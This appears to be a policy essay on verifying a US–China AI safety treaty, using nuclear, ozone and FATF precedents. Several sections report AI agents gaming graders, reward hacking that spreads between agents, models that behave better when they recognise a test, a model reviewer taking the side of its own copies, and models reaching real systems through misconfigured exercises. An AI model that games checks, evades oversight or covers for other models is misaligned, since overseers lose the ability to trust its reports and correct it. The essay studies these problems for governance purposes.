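| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was usually honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and usually dishonest when it had learned the opposite. In both cases it mostly went against OpenAI's leaders. A safety test that clearly rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy.

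The team mostly tested coding tasks, and safety training might have changed the result, so the figures may not apply to models that people can buy. The experiment also showed that the problem is hard to measure, since some models recognised the set-up as a test, and one wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for a bad answer may only teach it what graders want in that situation.

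### How cheating spreads between agents

Developers usually test one agent at a time, but the agents at OpenAI behaved as a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could hand in correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

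Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see one another's earlier work. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An inspector who tested agents individually would have found the 7% rate and might have approved the model for work in teams.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. After one round, 11% of agents were cheating, and three rounds later 30% were. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after three rounds was only 12%.

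The effect also has limits. Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model, although accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models and two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

### Whether these are only training faults

Supporters of the accident view can accept all this evidence and still say that it describes training faults and that "deception" is too strong a word. The agents at OpenAI had learned to get high scores, and many had impossible tasks. According to one researcher who spoke to METR, they had also learned to cooperate with other agents in some situations. When Hugging Face locked them out, some assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, which a determined enemy would be unlikely to do.

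Vaid's agents were also easily influenced. Cheating rose from 6% to 44% when they were told in one sentence that the system accepted code that passed the tests. Vaid suggests that the agents treated acceptance as permission or copied a method that worked, and neither explanation requires a secret aim. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that developers can train this fault away. If so, developers should find and fix such faults and tell one another about them, as reactor operators are supposed to do.

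An ordinary machine can also mislead honest people, though it has no intent to deceive. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because the light was off.

This objection is right about the cause. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, so it was an accident by the IAEA's definition. But a treaty also has to deal with how a fault behaves when people look for it. The light at Three Mile Island would have been just as wrong during an inspection, so an inspector with a second instrument could have discovered the problem.

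Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 10%. The calculation is the same whether the model is following a plan or has only learned a habit of behaving better in tests. A reactor's faults do not depend on whether the reactor is being tested.

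The reply is weaker on what to do about the problem. Constant checks might keep a model in line for years if it behaves well whenever it expects a grader to be looking. But a model with a long-term aim of its own might pass every check until it no longer needed to, with each pass giving people false confidence. Højmark and colleagues point out that the two kinds of model look alike under supervision, and their method does not distinguish between them.

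So far, the evidence points to bad habits rather than hidden long-term aims. In July, METR found no clear case of an agent hiding such an aim from people, though its searches could have missed one. But even a bad habit can make test results false, even if the developer reports them honestly, so other countries cannot rely on the developer's good faith as they might after an ordinary accident.

### False results from honest governments

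Anthropic has already given an honest account of its models that turned out to be incomplete. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 records. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

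Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found no further cases as serious. The first search failed because it was rushed, and there is no sign that a model hid anything. But if Anthropic's July statement had been a treaty declaration, it would have been sincere but wrong, and a rival government that learned of the fourth incident from a spy might well have suspected a cover-up.

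A government that secretly trained a forbidden model could exploit the same confusion by claiming that its AI agents had started the training on their own. After July 2026, other governments could not dismiss this claim as absurd, and they might need that government's own records to disprove it.

Inspectors would also need AI to read those records. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. At ten minutes per record, one person working full-time would need about 770 years to review them. But a model that reviews copies of itself, or closely related models, may share their faults.

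The investigators at OpenAI ran into this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack, in which copies of Sol had taken part. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but METR acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had.

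Using a second model from another developer would help if the two made different mistakes. If each misses 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of violations will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% still will. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of Mythos 5 in models from other developers, so inspectors should not assume that two companies' models fail independently.

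Vaid's reviewer is a more encouraging example because it rejected nearly every cheat. But it was checking short programs for a known kind of cheating, which is much easier than looking for an unknown kind in millions of long records.

### A common opponent

Nuclear safeguards inspectors have to suspect the host state, but if an AI model might be deceiving everyone, the inspectors and an honest host state both want to detect the deception. Neither the United States nor China gains anything from believing a false result about its own models. Unlike a state hiding plutonium, each therefore has a reason to want a second opinion, even from the other.

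Developers have a similar interest in one another's failures. Amodei wrote that less severe incidents of the same kind had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. Engineers in both countries could compare the signs that a model has recognised a test, or the mistakes their AI monitors make.

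But cooperation of this kind would produce less certainty than nuclear inspection does. When inspectors weigh plutonium, two rival governments can accept the result because weighing the metal does not change it. If American and Chinese experts tested a model together and it passed, each government might trust the other's experts completely and still doubt the result, because the model may have behaved differently when tested than it would in use.

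Openness, which peer review depends on, could make those doubts worse. The agents at OpenAI planned their cheating around a published paper that described their exercises. The paper misled them about OpenAI's scorer, but a more accurate description could have helped them cheat. If rivals published their tests to reassure each other, future models might learn to recognise the tests. The two governments would then need to keep the details of some tests secret from the models, while showing each other enough to prove that the tests were good.

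## What follows for the design of a treaty

Negotiators can use different nuclear templates for different parts of a treaty. A government could promise its rivals that it will report incidents, share safety methods, meet safety standards, limit training, and protect its models from theft. It would have different reasons to break each promise, so each needs its own kind of check.

| Obligation | Closest template | Who checks | How intrusive the check is | What follows a failure |
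|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Reactor accident | A joint office that compares reports with other evidence | Low, unless the office suspects a cover-up | Questions and help after a late report; penalties for a cover-up |
| Share safety methods | Reactor accident | Engineers from other developers | Low: documents and meetings, without access to models | Other developers stop sharing |
| Meet safety standards | Reactor accident, with a regulator added | The national regulator, with evaluators whom other countries accept | High, but mostly for people from the same country | A deadline for repairs, then an order to stop |
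| Limit training | Diversion | Joint inspectors | High in data centres, low for code and methods | The run stops; penalties if it was deliberate |
| Protect models from theft | Theft or sabotage | The host state | Low for foreigners | Warnings to other countries and help in finding the thief |

Governments would probably find incident reporting the easiest to accept. California, New York and China already have rules that require developers to report serious incidents, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A treaty could mostly require governments to pass on the reports they already collect.

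Safety standards need evaluators who understand frontier models and do not depend on the developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California had passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. It also reports that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 in AI credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A treaty would need its own budget for such work, because a rival government will doubt inspectors who rely on the developer's money.

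Penalties for losing a model to thieves would punish the victim. But the thief may be another party to the treaty, so the parties would also have to promise not to steal from one another. The United States and China similarly agreed in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. Their agreement did not provide for inspections, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

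A limit on AI training agreed between the United States and China would be closer to arms control than to IAEA safeguards, so the two countries would have to negotiate their own verification rules. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

### Protecting honest reports and punishing violations

A report of an accident may also be evidence of a violation. Suppose a model breaks out of a test, takes over some of its developer's chips and begins training a successor. The developer's government ought to warn other countries at once, but doing so would reveal a training run that it never declared. If the treaty punishes every undeclared run, the government has a reason to keep quiet. But forgiving every run that a government reports would let a cheat escape punishment by confessing whenever it expects inspectors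 to find out.

American pilots who report a violation to NASA avoid a penalty only if the violation was unintentional, they reported it within ten days, and the Federal Aviation Administration has not found another violation by them in the previous five years.

Removing names from reports would protect states less than it protects pilots. When two countries train most frontier models, each will know which reports came from the other.

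A treaty could separate corrective measures from penalties. Whatever the cause of an undeclared training run, the state would have to stop it, hand over the records and fix the fault. It would face penalties only if inspectors concluded that it had acted deliberately or hidden what happened. Reporting a run would still impose a burden, but governments would know in advance what it was and could keep it small. The November 2025 draft agreement does not make this distinction, since it treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

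### An undeclared training run

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Data centres keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat compares these records with lists of chips and can ask to visit if something looks wrong. The parties agree beforehand which breaches are serious and what the consequences will be.

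Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre has 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Its owner plans a 12-day run, which would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and so needs no declaration. The results are good, so the engineers let the run continue, and it crosses the limit on the fifteenth day. Inspectors notice a week later, when the run has used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The government says the engineers forgot to tell the staff who handle declarations.

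The treaty could allow this explanation if the government had reported the overrun within, say, three days of exceeding the limit and before inspectors asked about it. The government in this case did not meet this condition, although it may not have known about the overrun. Counting the three days from when the government finds out would be fairer, but inspectors would have to take its word for the date.

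A cheat could prepare a confession in advance and send it on the third day, after gaining three days of forbidden training. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the treaty could remove most of that gain by requiring the state to return to the last copy from before the crossing and delete everything later. In this case the developer would lose about seven and a half days of work, or $7 million at $2 per chip per hour. An honest developer could afford that, but a cheat could agree to the deletion and secretly keep the finished model.

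Inspectors would also look for records that support the government's account. A real overrun should leave a request to extend the run, messages about the good results and a log with no gaps. But a government planning to cheat could have its engineers write those messages while giving the real order in person. It could also blame its AI agents for starting the run.

Measurements from outside the chips are harder to fake. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) presents a monitor that learned to recognize permitted work from the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson then tested it on forbidden training disguised in five ways. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000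 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips changing together.

The monitor depends on a sample that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the sample, the monitor can miss later training. The most important time for an operator to cheat would therefore be the day inspectors set up their equipment, and inspectors would need to control what the chips run that day.

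Repeated overruns are further evidence, since a state that keeps making the same mistake is either cheating or not trying to stop. But large countries will make more honest mistakes. If each developer has a 5% chance of an accidental overrun a year, a country with 20 developers has a 64% chance of at least one and a 26% chance of two or more. Counting overruns by developer would be fairer to large countries, but a cheating state could then give each forbidden run to a different company.

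Even under these rules, a careful cheat could still exceed the limit once every few years by documenting the overrun well and confessing it promptly. Negotiators should therefore set the limit low enough that one overrun would not produce a dangerous model or a decisive lead.

### How inspectors have treated such excuses before

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier without declaring it. The government said it had only just found out. It had earlier refused inspectors' requests to visit its laser laboratories, so the disclosure was partly a response to their scrutiny. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

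Iran's programme was much larger, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. Wasil and colleagues recount that, after inspections, the board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The board could reasonably treat the two cases differently because of the amounts involved and South Korea's cooperation. But South Korea was also an American ally, and Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued that the board should have found it in breach too. An AI treaty that relied on a political vote to distinguish error from violation would face the same complaint.

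The Security Council could not punish the United States or China, since each has a veto. If one broke the treaty, the other's main remedy would be to stop complying too, which might end the treaty. In August 2022 Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and it suspended its participation six months later. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still respect the limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance any longer.

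Smaller penalties, agreed in advance, might prevent a minor breach from ending the treaty. For example, a state in breach might have to admit extra inspectors for a year or lower its training limit. Neither penalty requires a Security Council vote, though a state could still refuse to accept it.

### Treaties that combine the templates

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and uses parts of them to design a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine each model, the security around it and the company's governance. A network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

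The audits of models and companies resemble reactor reviews, and the security audits borrow from the protection of nuclear material. The power to pause goes further than anything in nuclear governance, because the IAEA cannot close a reactor.

That power would depend on tests that may be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that tests cannot currently certify a model as safe. The treaty therefore has to specify whether training continues after an inconclusive test. It would continue if the institutes must prove danger and stop if the developer must prove safety. Researchers in the review disagree about who should bear the burden of proof and about where oversight should begin, with proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

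Institutes would also need to be independent of their governments to pause a national champion. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff at the American centre were informally reporting to a White House office. A Chinese institute is unlikely to be more independent. And if either country's institute could pause the other's models, it would face pressure to use that power for commercial or military advantage.

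The plan in AI 2040 relies more on published research and inspected chips than on anyone's judgement of a model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says the checks would start with inference, meaning the use of finished models. Inspectors could rerun samples of a data centre's work, as under the November 2025 draft, and would also have to account for any undeclared computing. These checks could support a complete pause in training. Inspectors would later verify training itself, which is harder but would let developers train within limits. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into verifying inference alone.

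A summary of Plan A, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), says the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty pausing training today would probably have to shut data centres down, though better tools would let them reopen. As a last resort, Plan A relies on a threat to destroy the chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

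Publishing all AI research also gives away a lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspections would not settle this, because the governments would be arguing about who ends up ahead, not who might cheat.

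In November 2026, members of the same project proposed a smaller first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of computing it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%.

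Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would fail against a determined cheat, but think that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, a company with a million chips like those in the undeclared run could hide the work of 60,000, enough to cross the 10²⁵ limit in about five days. Such disclosures could show that a company had slowed down a great deal, but could not be used to enforce a limit on single runs.

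### Warning signs and brakes

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. The two countries would choose early warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in computing. When the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause certain steps before the ability arrived. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also proposes early-warning thresholds for models that come close to a red line.

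The proposal is less demanding than a permanent limit, because it doesn't restrict governments until a warning sign appears. It also suits countries that disagree about the danger, since a government that thinks disaster is unlikely should expect the restrictions never to take effect, and so expects to give up little by agreeing to them.

Measuring the signs would be harder. Inspectors could count chips, but they would need people inside a company to learn how much research its AI does, and METR and Anthropic found even that evidence difficult to interpret. A developer close to the limit would also have a reason to choose the interpretation that let it continue. Wagman accepts that embedded evaluators work inside a company and do not settle matters between rival states. She wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that governments choose to comply,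 though she does not expect verification to be perfect.

Her model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose risk group she chaired. The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It publishes 40 recommendations for national laws and institutions. To assess a country, a team of officials from other countries studies its laws, visits for two or three weeks, and grades both the laws and their results. So far this resembles nuclear peer review, except that the FATF publishes the reports.

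A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve. After that, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" with a plan for fixing the problems. The worst cases, such as North Korea, go on a "black list." The FATF cannot fine anyone, and most of the punishment comes from foreign banks, which make extra checks on payments to listed countries or refuse them.

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman writes that this system changed behaviour "at scale" without a treaty that took decades to ratify. Independent research partly supports her. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing. In 2021 the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

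The effect on crime is less impressive. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still applied them poorly. A UN study in 2011 estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the world's criminal money. Countries can pass laws to get off a list without catching many more criminals. AI developers could similarly write excellent safety plans without getting better at controlling their models.

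The FATF is also lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it did not list the country. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, yet Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia failed. An AI version of the FATF might work well on smaller countries that host data centres and need foreign chips and customers. It would have less influence over China, which the United States already denies its best chips, or over the United States, which controls much of the supply.

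### Whether to begin with a weak treaty

The United States and China have begun with notification, but they are moving slowly. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the September summit, Bessent still described the incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

Some specialists think modest talks are right for now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating anything like an arms control deal. They would leave out export controls because including them could make the talks fail. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency. Officials who have already handled a few minor incidents together should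 find it easier to believe a warning about a serious one.

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for starting small. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments already had a forum for negotiations, and they agreed on binding limits in 1987.

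Other weak treaties stayed weak. Negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its companies' secrets. The Vienna Declaration also gave governments something to announce instead of a binding rule on reactors. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) makes a similar complaint about the White House accord, which lets AI companies define their own oversight. The accord may yet become stricter. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that the companies have since promised minimum standards by 31 January 2027.

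The history of nuclear test bans supports both sides. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, but the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, so that year's treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. Daley uses the episode to show that governments, rather than experts, decide how much doubt to accept. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, and with it much of the public anger that had pushed governments to negotiate. The two countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

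Work on verification continued. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996 but is still not in force.

AI developers may move too fast to give governments 33 years. If verification equipment takes one to two years to develop, waiting to start until notification has built trust could delay a later treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks with China to prepare verification measures now. Engineers from both countries could test power monitors on ordinary chips running harmless programs. These tests would reveal little about either side's models and would not commit either government to a limit.

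An expiry date could keep pressure on the parties to negotiate a stronger treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their 1972 agreement on long-range missiles to five years because they meant to replace it with a fuller treaty. They signed the replacement in 1979, two years late, and the US Senate never approved it, though both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did. An AI notification treaty could likewise lapse after three years unless the parties added inspections. But if they failed to agree, they would lose the warning channel. It would be safer to make the duty to report accidents permanent and let only the benefits expire, such as access to each other's safety research.
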